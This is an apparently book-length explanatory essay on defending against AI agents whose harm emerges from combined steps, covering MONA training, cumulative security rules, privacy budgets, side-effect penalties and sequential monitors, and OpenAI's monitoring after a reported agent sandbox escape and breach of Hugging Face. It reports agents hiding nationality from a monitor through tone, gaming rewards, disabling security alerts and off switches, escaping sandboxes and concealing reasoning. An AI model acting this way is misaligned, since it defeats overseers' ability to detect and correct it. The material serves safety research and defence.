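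In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Agents with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. In one example, an agent described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. These agents scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised them. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without that information, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their performance.

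The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a second reward. Heath (2026) reports figures from the original project's released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. With ordinary training, the agent used this trick 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never used the trick and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

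That MONA agent had a perfect overseer, whose approval the researchers calculated from a strategy they already knew to be good. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples. His best agent never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this low success rate to short training, about 1,500 steps compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that the learned overseer prevented it, because an agent this weak would seldom manage to cheat anyway.

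### What MONA costs and leaves open

MONA agents earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained agents, almost by definition. This was an improvement in the programming test, where the reward was misleading, but MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would not have approved it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

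The overseer also cannot improve its judgments just by watching how plans turn out. In the loan setting, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The agents again learned to pass on nationality, because rewrites that revealed it led to better results.

MONA does not prevent schemes that need only one step. In the programming test, an agent could write code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. They argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect, but designers must make the steps small enough to judge. The office agent that emails the payroll does the damage with that email alone, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseer disapproved of the email.

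Filan questioned whether the short-sighted training explained the result in the programming test. If the grader had rewarded correctness alone, easy tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, so the agent would have had no incentive to avoid them. Lindner said the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little, and this was probably the main reason the agent did not write easy ones. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the grader a fair model of a person who cannot fully judge the tests but finds trivial ones odd.

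Filan also raised with Lindner an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to become a bestseller. If they fail to see that the book will be propaganda, their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer's opinion of the current step. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the schemes an AI is likely to try first will look strange to people, so training will not reinforce them.

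MONA thus weakens the first of Yudkowsky's three conditions for schemes that depend on later rewards. It does not limit the length of the plans an agent can carry out, and an agent that acquired a harmful goal some other way may still pursue it over many steps.

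## Rules that remember earlier steps and rules that limit the total

Guards who cannot retrain an agent can still change the rules it works under. However well drafted, a rule that applies to each step separately cannot catch a danger that arises only when the steps are combined. Cumulative rules avoid this limit by using a record of earlier steps or a running total of their effects, but both methods have drawbacks.

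### Why a single-step rule must block honest work

A single-step rule blocks every step in a fixed set B and allows all others, whatever came before. Suppose a harmful plan consists of steps h₁ to hₙ, each of which also occurs in some acceptable piece of work. To stop the plan, the rule must block at least one of these steps, say hₖ. Then hₖ is in B, so the rule also blocks it in the acceptable work. So no single-step rule can stop the plan without causing a false block elsewhere.

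Blocking steps at random is a poor defense because it also blocks honest work. Suppose the office checker blocks each payroll read and each outside email independently with probability q. It stops the two-step leak with probability 1 − (1 − q)². Stopping nine leaks in ten requires a q of about 68%, which would also block about two-thirds of honest reads and emails.

The proof treats two steps as the same if they are identical in the checker's input, so it depends on how much of each step the checker receives. It does not show how many false blocks will occur. If honest work needs hₖ once a year, the firm can block that step and let a manager handle the exception.

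### A rule with one bit of memory

The firm can do better if its checker records whether the agent has opened the payroll file. The checker is then a machine with two states.

| State | Agent opens the payroll file | Agent sends an outside email | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not opened (start) | Allow, and move to "opened" | Allow | Allow |
| Opened | Allow | Block | Allow |

This machine blocks nothing on a day when the agent only answers pay questions or only writes to suppliers. It also stops the leak, which no single-step rule could do without blocking one of those two jobs. The firm could avoid blocking a legitimate supplier email after a pay question by giving the agent a separate session for each job, provided nothing the agent reads in one session reaches the other.

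Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost the same machine to explain what such checkers can and cannot do. He considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a mechanism may keep a record of every earlier step, but it has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

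Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only *safety properties*. A run is everything a program does from start to finish, and whether it satisfies a safety property depends on that run alone. If a run violates the property, it does so at some definite step, and no possible continuation after that step can undo the violation.

The payroll rule has this form because the agent breaks it by sending the email, which it cannot take back. The rule "a seller must eventually deliver what the customer paid for" doesn't have this form, because at any moment the seller may still deliver. A checker can block the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller can then do nothing. A checker also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than ten seconds is broken at a definite moment, but a checker can't stop time from passing.

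A cap on a total is also a safety property if later steps cannot lower the total. The agent breaks it at the step that takes the total over the cap, and the checker can refuse that step. Schneider noted that some policies need memory that grows without end, for instance to store an ever-larger sum, though he did not expect this to matter in practice. A cap avoids this problem because the checker never has to store a total larger than the cap.

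Schneider's result is encouraging for cumulative rules, since a machine with enough memory can forbid any combination of steps within one run. But the rules still have to specify the right combination, and the checker has to recognise each step in it. Schneider warned that a rule against sending after reading works only if "sending" includes every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the office, one of those ways is a shared folder that a contractor can open. The program must also be unable to alter the checker's record.

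### The Chinese Wall

The payroll machine guards against one pair of steps, but a single rule can sometimes cover many pairs. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes such a rule from finance, under which a market analyst who has inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's requirements on this had the force of law.

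Brewer and Nash sort companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst may open a company's files if he has already opened that company's files, or if he has opened none from any company in its class. A new analyst can therefore start anywhere. Once he has opened Oil Company A's files, he cannot open Oil Company B's, though he can still open Bank A's. If he had started with Oil Company B, he would have lost access to Oil Company A's files. Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's theory, place such history-based rules among those a checker can enforce.

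A class of 20 competing companies contains 190 forbidden pairs, but the guards only have to know which companies compete with each other, without writing down each pair. This partly answers line 1 of the argument, that nobody can list harmful plans in advance, because guards may still be able to list the things that should not be combined.

Fixed permissions cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier access. Brewer and Nash compared their rule with the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard for military systems in which a user's clearance and a file's label determine access. Suppose a manager wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's files. Whether this is safe depends on what the analyst has already read, and the labels do not record that.

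The false blocks create a staffing problem. A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and sometimes more. Five analysts might each cover a different car maker, but if all five have also chosen to work on Oil Company A, none of them can open the files of Oil Company B.

Two analysts can also defeat the basic rule together. One copies information from Oil Company A's files into Bank A's. The other, who covers Oil Company B and Bank A, reads it there, and neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to a company's files only if he cannot read any other company's confidential data. An analyst with two clients can then write to neither client's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considered this very restrictive. He relaxed the rule and instead added more walls to stop information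 from spreading indirectly.

The office agent's separate sessions need a similar rule. If the agent can save notes in one session and read them in another, it can carry the salaries into the second session, where the machine will still be in its starting state.

### Leaks that do not show in a single run

Even a complete record of what an agent did leaves out what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a supplier asks which day to deliver. One agent always answers "Tuesday". Another answers "Tuesday" if the office manager earns less than 50,000 and "Wednesday" otherwise. The manager earns 41,000, so both agents read the payroll file and send the same email. Only the second agent's email tells a supplier who knows its rule that the manager earns less than 50,000, but a checker with a perfect record of these steps cannot tell the two agents apart.

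In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a name to policies that depend on this kind of comparison. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of runs a system could produce. Their main examples concern secrecy. One of them, noninterference, requires the system to look the same to ordinary users when the commands of users with access to secrets are removed. Nobody can check this from one run, because it depends on what happens in another.

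Averages can raise the same difficulty. A checker can test whether the mean response time within one run is below a second. But if the policy limits the mean over all runs, a slow run may be acceptable because the others are fast.

A checker can still prevent leaks like the delivery-date trick if it enforces a stricter rule. The two-state machine blocks every outside email after the payroll file has been opened, so it blocks "Tuesday" from both agents. Schneider observed that all monitors said to stop the flow of information work this way. They forbid a larger set of runs that a checker can recognise, which also blocks some honest work.

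Restricting a system further can also make it violate a policy it previously satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If someone removes the first two options, every output is the secret, which violates the policy. With a safety property, by contrast, removing some of a system's runs never makes the remaining ones violate the policy.

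*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the methods researchers have since developed for stating such policies and checking systems against them. The firm can test an AI agent in a simple way that it cannot test an employee, by running copies of it on two payroll files that differ in a single salary and comparing the emails. Language models vary their wording from run to run, so the firm would need many runs to find a weak connection, and it would find only connections with the secrets it had thought to vary.

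### Two permitted queries that reveal a salary

Guards can limit how much a person learns in total instead of forbidding particular combinations. The need is clearest in a database that gives out only totals. Suppose a firm lets its managers ask for the combined pay of any group of at least five employees. One manager learns that the ten people in an office earn a combined 520,000. He then asks about everyone in the office except Anna and learns that they earn 460,000. The rule allows both queries, and neither answer alone reveals Anna's salary, but subtracting one from the other shows that she earns 60,000.

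The firm could record past queries and refuse any new query whose group differs from an earlier one by a single person. The manager can get around this with three queries. He divides Anna's nine colleagues into group X, with four people, and group Y, with five.

| Query | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and group X | 5 | 250,000 |
| Anna and group Y | 6 | 330,000 |
| Groups X and Y | 9 | 460,000 |

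The first two totals add up to 580,000. Subtracting the third leaves 120,000, which is twice Anna's salary. No two of these groups differ by one person, so the new rule allows all three queries. The firm could forbid this pattern too, but others use four or more queries.

People who publish data faced this problem long ago. As Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) recount in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, early methods removed names and other identifiers, but failed because the remaining details could still identify people when combined. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proposed *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each answer and quantifies how much the answer can reveal.

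That number, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can affect the answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in Anna's salary. A query costs ε if, for every possible answer,

P(answer given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer given D′).

With ε = 0.1, changing Anna's salary makes any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose the manager already knows everyone else's pay and thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna earns more than 50,000. After one such query, he can be at most 52.5% sure.

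Privacy losses add across queries. If the database draws fresh noise for every answer, the probability of two particular answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the two limits multiply: e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. A cap of 1 on the total, often called a *privacy budget*, allows ten queries at 0.1 or two at 0.5, after which the database must refuse further queries. By then the manager can be at most 73% sure.

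This limit holds for any ten queries, including the ones in the table and cleverer sets nobody has thought of yet. The firm needs to know only how much each query counts toward the limit, so it does not have to guess the plan.

This makes the firm's answers less accurate. If salaries can lie anywhere between 0 and 100,000, one person can change a total by up to 100,000. The standard method then adds noise with an average size of 100,000 divided by ε, which is a million when ε is 0.1. An error of that size makes the answer useless for an office whose total pay is 520,000, but it is only about 0.2% of the total for a company with 10,000 employees and a total of 520 million.

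The cap also cannot reset each day, as a bank's cash count does, because a manager who got a new budget daily could repeat his query until the noise averaged out. If all users share one budget, the database does not need to identify who is asking, but the first few people to ask may use it up for everyone else.

### Measuring what a language model gives away

Glukhov and colleagues extend this reasoning to task-splitting. Filters for language models usually judge whether a reply looks harmful. The paper instead measures how much closer the replies bring a misuser to a forbidden answer. Let p be the probability he gives to the correct answer before he uses the model, and p′ the probability he gives to it afterwards. The leakage is

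p′ × log(p′ / p).

If his confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, it has also grown ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The difference comes from the first factor, p′, which is included because a person who is still 99% sure that the answer is wrong has gained little he can use.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 744 questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice set on dangerous knowledge, chosen because safety filters flagged them when they were asked directly. A small model could send a larger one at most six requests per question. On average, splitting the question leaked more information than a common jailbreak method, and it set off the filters less often.

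For a defence, they imagine a mechanism that stands between the model and its users and may alter the replies. It must keep the expected leakage of any single reply to at most ε, whatever the misuser asks. Over k replies they then prove that

total expected leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how far the replies depend on one another, given the answer the misuser is after. If they are independent in this sense, D is zero and leaks add up just as privacy costs do, so ten replies at 0.1 leak at most 1.

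D matters most when the pieces are useless apart. Each of the two random numbers that together reveal a salary leaks nothing alone, so kε is zero and D accounts for the whole leak. A guard who added up the separate leaks would record a total of zero while the recipient worked out the salary. Differential privacy avoids this only because the database draws new noise each time, whereas the agent computed its second number from the first.

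The paper describes one simple mechanism that meets the limit. With probability t it passes on the model's real reply, and otherwise it sends something safe, such as an empty message. It sets t to ε/L, capped at 1, where L is the most that a single reply could leak. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, t is 5%, so an honest user whose questions go through the mechanism loses 19 replies in 20.

Cleverer mechanisms could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any mechanism can be. Roughly, a user can learn a lot only if the information he wants is not itself forbidden. A vaccine researcher who needs the same fact as someone planning misuse can learn no more of it than that person can.

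Their experiments tested the attack, not this defence, and a company that tried to build it would have trouble finding L. It would need to know which answers are forbidden, what misusers already believe, and which of all possible questions would help them most. A multiple-choice test supplies the forbidden answers, and researchers can measure the small model's beliefs directly. Nobody has comparable figures for the people who use a chatbot. A list of forbidden conclusions is still easier to write than a list of plans, because each conclusion covers every route that leads to it.

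### Penalties for changing the world

Agents can also do harm that has nothing to do with information, such as deleting files or breaking equipment. Some researchers have tried to attach a general cost to such changes, so that nobody has to list them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, which leaves it with

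r − β × d(present state, baseline state).

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world is from some baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The cook's robot still breaks eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. A robot crossing a room goes around the vase, because saving a few seconds is worth less than the penalty for breaking it.

The measure d has to grow with the damage. One candidate depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so the agent gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. They propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world.

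Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. They generated these goals at random, and in their small test worlds as few as five made an agent careful. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on improves its ability to achieve almost any goal.

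How small changes add up depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent deletes 100 files, one per step, and its colleagues delete 30 others just after it starts. Let d be the number of files missing relative to the baseline.

| Baseline | The present compared with | Penalty at the 100th step | Sum over all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | 130 | 8,050 |
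| Inaction throughout | The world if the agent had never acted | 100 | 5,050 |
| Inaction at this step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | 1 | 100 |

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for what its colleagues did, which gives it a reason to stop them. Krakovna et al. tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline and either of the two better measures, the agent took the dish off the belt.

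Using inaction throughout as the baseline removes that fault but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Using inaction at this step as the baseline avoids both faults because it penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. All versions of the penalty passed the sushi and vase tests with this baseline. But the baseline moves with the agent, so the hundredth deletion gets the same penalty as the first. Schelling's parents likewise compared each of their child's moves with the last one.

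How serious this is depends on how the guards use the penalty. If they block any step with a penalty above 2, all 100 deletions get through. If they subtract the penalty from the agent's reward, the penalties add up to 100 but don't limit the number of deletions. For example, if each deletion earns the agent 0.5 and β is 0.1, the agent gains 0.4 every time and never has a reason to stop.

If the baseline is inaction throughout, an agent that kept deleting files would incur a penalty of 0.1 × t at step t, which would exceed the reward from the sixth step on. An agent that plans ahead would do best to leave all the files alone until the last four steps and then delete one at each, because every deletion adds 0.1 to the penalty at that step and every later one. Neither baseline sets a firm limit, and the published tests do not show which handles a gradual build-up better, because the result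 of each test depends on a single event.

The moving baseline works better when the harm from a combination of steps arrives all at once. If a firm has three backup copies of a file, deleting the third removes options that deleting the first two did not. A good measure of lost options rises sharply at that step, and the agent receives a penalty for the full increase.

It does worse when the harm arrives late. A vase the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues give a clearer example, in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Comparing "switch disabled" with "agent shut down" would give a penalty of 250 at the settings they used. But an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so under the simple version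 of their method, the penalty for disabling it at the first step is only 1. In the tests, agents with this version disabled the switch.

The remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more after each choice, and compare the two futures. That requires a good model of the world, and Turner and colleagues looked only nine steps ahead. It also requires a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. A rule that uses that crash as its baseline would not penalize the driver for spilling coffee over the seats.

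The guards also need a weight for the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts this weight while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The total can still grow as the agent takes more actions. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 actions lead to 100 bad outcomes.

### What a cap needs

To cap total harm, guards need a way to measure the harm of each step before they allow it. A database can calculate how much a query will add to the total before answering it, and a dealer can add a cash payment to the buyer's total before handing over the car. Guards that learn of the harm only afterwards can keep an accurate total, but they cannot refuse the step that takes it over the limit.

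Many quantities that are easy to measure are useless for limiting harm. A limit on how many characters an agent sends, for example, ignores what those characters reveal. Suppose the firm let the office agent send at most 1,000 characters a day outside the firm once it had opened the payroll file. A salary has five digits, so the agent could still send 200 salaries a day. A limit low enough to protect even one salary would stop the agent from telling a supplier which day to deliver.

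The guards also have to know how the amounts combine. They can count deleted files and add up the amounts for noisy answers, but adding up amounts doesn't work for the two random numbers. The guards could rate that pair correctly if they looked at both numbers together and thought to add them, but then they would be interpreting the agent's steps rather than just keeping a total.

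## Monitors that read the whole sequence of actions

When a running total is not enough, as with the two random numbers that together reveal a salary, guards can use a language model to review the agent's steps so far and assess what they amount to together. This is similar to how a court weighs a series of incidents in a harassment case, except that the model can assess the steps before the agent takes the next one.

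### How a sequential monitor works

A *sequential monitor* runs each time the agent proposes a step. It adds the step to a record of the user's request, the earlier steps and their results, then uses a language model to assess whether the steps in the record, taken together, are becoming harmful. Depending on the answer, it allows the step, pauses the agent for human review, or blocks the step.

In the office, such a monitor can let the agent read the payroll file but stop it from then emailing a stranger. It can also allow the supplier note that the two-state machine had to block, because it can read the note and find no pay data in it.

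Rereading the whole record at every step takes a lot of compute. If each step adds 500 words, a monitor that reads each step alone reads 50,000 words over 100 steps, while one that rereads the whole record each time reads about 2.5 million. A small, fast model is therefore preferable for this kind of monitor. Shortening the record also reduces the reading, but it may remove the step that mattered.

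### Cheap monitors against split tasks

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) tests whether a cheap model is good enough for this kind of monitoring. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into parts that look benign. Against GPT-4o, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average. A cheap monitor with carefully written instructions judged the accumulated requests as each new one arrived, and had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than o3-mini and Llama Guard 4 (a newer version of Meta's filter), while cutting cost by 90% and delay by half.

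A misuser might try to hide the parts of a dangerous plan among other requests, so the researchers mixed in large numbers of random tasks and had a program search for ways past the monitor. The monitor remained effective, and they conclude that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

The parts of each task arrived in one conversation, so GPT-4o could see the earlier ones, and it still complied. Having the history was evidently not enough without a separate monitor used only to assess where the conversation was leading. But the result is optimistic because the monitor received every part, in order. Brown and colleagues tested a per-user record of prompts on a harder problem, picking out a few suspicious requests from as many as 400. The usefulness of a 93% success rate also depends on how often the monitor blocks legitimate work.

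### Predicting a violation

The step-by-step checks that Dhodapkar and Pishori tried on their office tasks caught only about half of the violations. Giving the language-model judge the three latest steps as context barely helped, since the judge caught only two more of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged three more of the 34 safe runs.

Their own monitor, SafetyDrift, estimates what is likely to happen next. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These have five, four and three possible values, and twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five levels of risk. The researchers used 285 training runs to calculate how often agents moved from each level to each of the others in one step. If P is the table of these probabilities, the table Pʰ gives the probability of reaching a violation within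 h steps. The monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, compared with 588 milliseconds for the language-model judge.

The risk depended heavily on the kind of task, so the monitor uses a separate table for each.

| Kind of task | Runs that ended in a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
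| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% |
| Debugging code | 2 of 67 | Under 5% |

On the test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%).

A much cruder rule, which flags every run in the first two rows of the table and none in the others, would do about as well as the monitor. It would catch 180 of all 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The researchers kept the same proportions in the test set, so there the rule would catch about 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 of 34 safe runs. The monitor got the same scores, so they do not show that it learned anything from the agent's steps beyond the kind of task. The monitor may still be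 better at timing, because it can let an agent work until the risk rises. It also relies on much the same rules that the researchers used to label violations, so a leak that those rules miss would count as safe in both the labels and the monitor's output.

A monitor that acts on a forecast also has to stop agents that have done nothing wrong yet. In data handling, at least a third of the agents it stopped would not have committed a violation within the next five steps.

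### Building the history into the agent's choices

An agent's developer can try to change what the agent proposes instead of checking its actions afterward. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, give two reasons to prefer this approach. First, a checker has to handle the format of every tool's commands, which varies from system to system. Second, a model sometimes writes a refusal while still issuing the forbidden command.

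The ReDiR method adds a small component to the agent's model. Before each action, the component compresses the history into a set of numbers and feeds them into the model, which is otherwise unchanged. The researchers train the component on pairs of conversations with the same harmful goal, which the user states openly in one version and spreads over several turns in the other. They collect the model's safe responses to the open version and train the component to make the model respond the same way to the other.

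With three small models, ReDiR cut the success rate of attacks to below 8%, compared with about 20% to 34% for the best competing defence. Dai and colleagues trained it on tasks with one kind of tool, and the rate stayed below 7% on eight other kinds. Agents also stopped early on harmful tasks, which shortened the time they took by up to 89%.

The component helps the model recognise harm in a scattered request when it would already recognise that harm in a plain one, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise new kinds of harm. This suits task-splitting, where an honest description of the whole task reveals the misuse. It would help less with an agent that leaks customer records by accident, because "summarise the feedback and share it with the team" sounds harmless even when stated openly. The defender also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a firm that rents a model from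 another company usually doesn't have.

### A step-level guard that uses the whole history

The monitor in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a cumulative rule, although the paper describes it as "step-level". Before each tool call, the monitor receives the user's request, all the earlier actions and results, and the proposed action. It uses this whole history to decide about the one proposed step.

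The monitor's training data is meant to teach it that the same tool can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. A program writes a run in which an agent goes wrong, then marks the first unsafe step. It keeps everything before that step and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent declines to take the step and one in which it notices the danger and finishes the job safely. In a further run, an agent uses the same tools for legitimate work.

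On two benchmarks of attacks on agents, StepGuard reduced the attackers' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' success at their proper tasks fell by only 2.8 points. An early version blocked too much, so the researchers gave more training weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two kinds to 8.0 points, from 13.0 with standard training.

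More context did not always help. StepGuard judged 95.7% of the actions in one test set correctly but only 73.8% in another. Llama Guard 3, a filter built for isolated prompts and replies, scored 82.2% on that second set. The training data also includes only scenarios with exactly one step at which things go wrong, because the program discards all others. A harm that builds up through many similar steps may have no single step like that.

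Guards could go further and forbid any step that "materially advances a harmful plan". Line 3 of the argument would then be false by definition, because every harmful plan contains a step that advances it. The guards would no longer have to describe every harmful plan in advance, but a checker could apply this category only if it could recognise the plan a step belongs to.

That is still an improvement, because the proof about single-step rules does not apply to a monitor that can treat the same step differently depending on the steps before it.

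The gain is smaller when the record doesn't include the fact that decides the case, such as whether a hacker has the permission he claims. The new category also doesn't specify how early to intervene. If a judge stops the agent as soon as it opens the payroll file, just to be safe, it causes the same false blocks as a single-step rule.

### How OpenAI monitors its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already seen a long-running model get around its safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. It described the new system in October, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises the system's four layers.

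| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's internal activity | Small classifiers called activation probes pick out possible problems cheaply, with many false alarms |
| 1 | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | An AI reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests |
| 2 | The wider history of the work | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence |
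| 3 | Network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation | For sensitive work, an investigator decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes layer 0 to the reviewer, in case the probes missed something. Activity from training runs for its most advanced models and from its employees' use of the programming agent Codex skips layer 0 and goes to the reviewer.

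For this work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer therefore often reads steps after the agent has taken them, unlike a monitor that checks every step in advance. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) acknowledges that the reviewer works best when agents reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. OpenAI has found that models can learn to hide misconduct if revealing it lowers their reward in training, so it doesn't change the reward when a monitor flags a training sample. This may keep the reasoning honest for longer, but *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI, reports that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning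 reveals.

A monitor also needs alerts that the agent cannot switch off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the real agents first tried to escape as early as 9 July, and the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI employees found clues in the company's logs only on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

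OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying this incident, and it did not publish detection rates for other cases. An outside review of the earlier version found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has closed.

The replay is also weak evidence about plans made of innocuous steps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software-download service to get out of their sandbox, and used exposed credentials in the attack. Any sensible list of forbidden actions would include both. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these tests in July, so much of the improvement may come from switching them on.

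The weeks before the escape would be a harder test. In May, agents had begun using the same download service to communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not expected. In early July, they compromised the service and caused an outage. A monitor that identified the May communication as a warning sign would have given OpenAI about two months' warning.

A case from September is better evidence that the system works in practice, because it happened during a live training run. A model used DNS, the internet's address system, to get online from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But this step was plainly forbidden too, and the model had already reached the internet by the time the monitors flagged it.

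### The cost of false alarms

False alarms limit what OpenAI can do with its monitors. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training its most advanced models can wake a responder at any hour. Other alerts reach people during working hours, and those from employees' use of Codex are switched off. The July agents were taking a test, not being trained, so a similar alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. That is about twice the warning that the replay gave. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

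Several layers of review reduce false alarms but also miss some harmful sessions. Suppose the first layer flags 10% of honest sessions, the second flags 5% of those it receives, and the third flags 10% of those it receives. Out of 10,000 honest sessions, 1,000 reach the second layer, 50 reach the third, and 5 reach a person. But if the three layers flag 95%, 90% and 90% of the harmful sessions they receive, only about 77% of harmful sessions reach a person.

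A false alarm is less disruptive if the monitor lets the user decide whether to continue instead of blocking the work. With OpenAI's most capable models, the monitor can pause a customer's conversation and show the user what it found, and OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the case. This works well when an agent has gone further than its user wanted, but it does little against misuse, because the person who planned the harm decides whether to continue. Enterprise customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams, which helps if an employee is misusing the model.

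It is also hard to measure how often a monitor misses something. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe. If an evaluator checks n independent sessions and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that fewer than one session in 100,000 goes wrong, they would have to check about 300,000 sessions without finding a failure, using a method that would recognise one.

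### Harm done before the pattern shows

Even a perfectly accurate monitor can recognise a plan too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a plan does its harm at step k and first becomes recognisable from the record at step m. A monitor that checks each step before it happens can prevent the harm only if m is no later than k.

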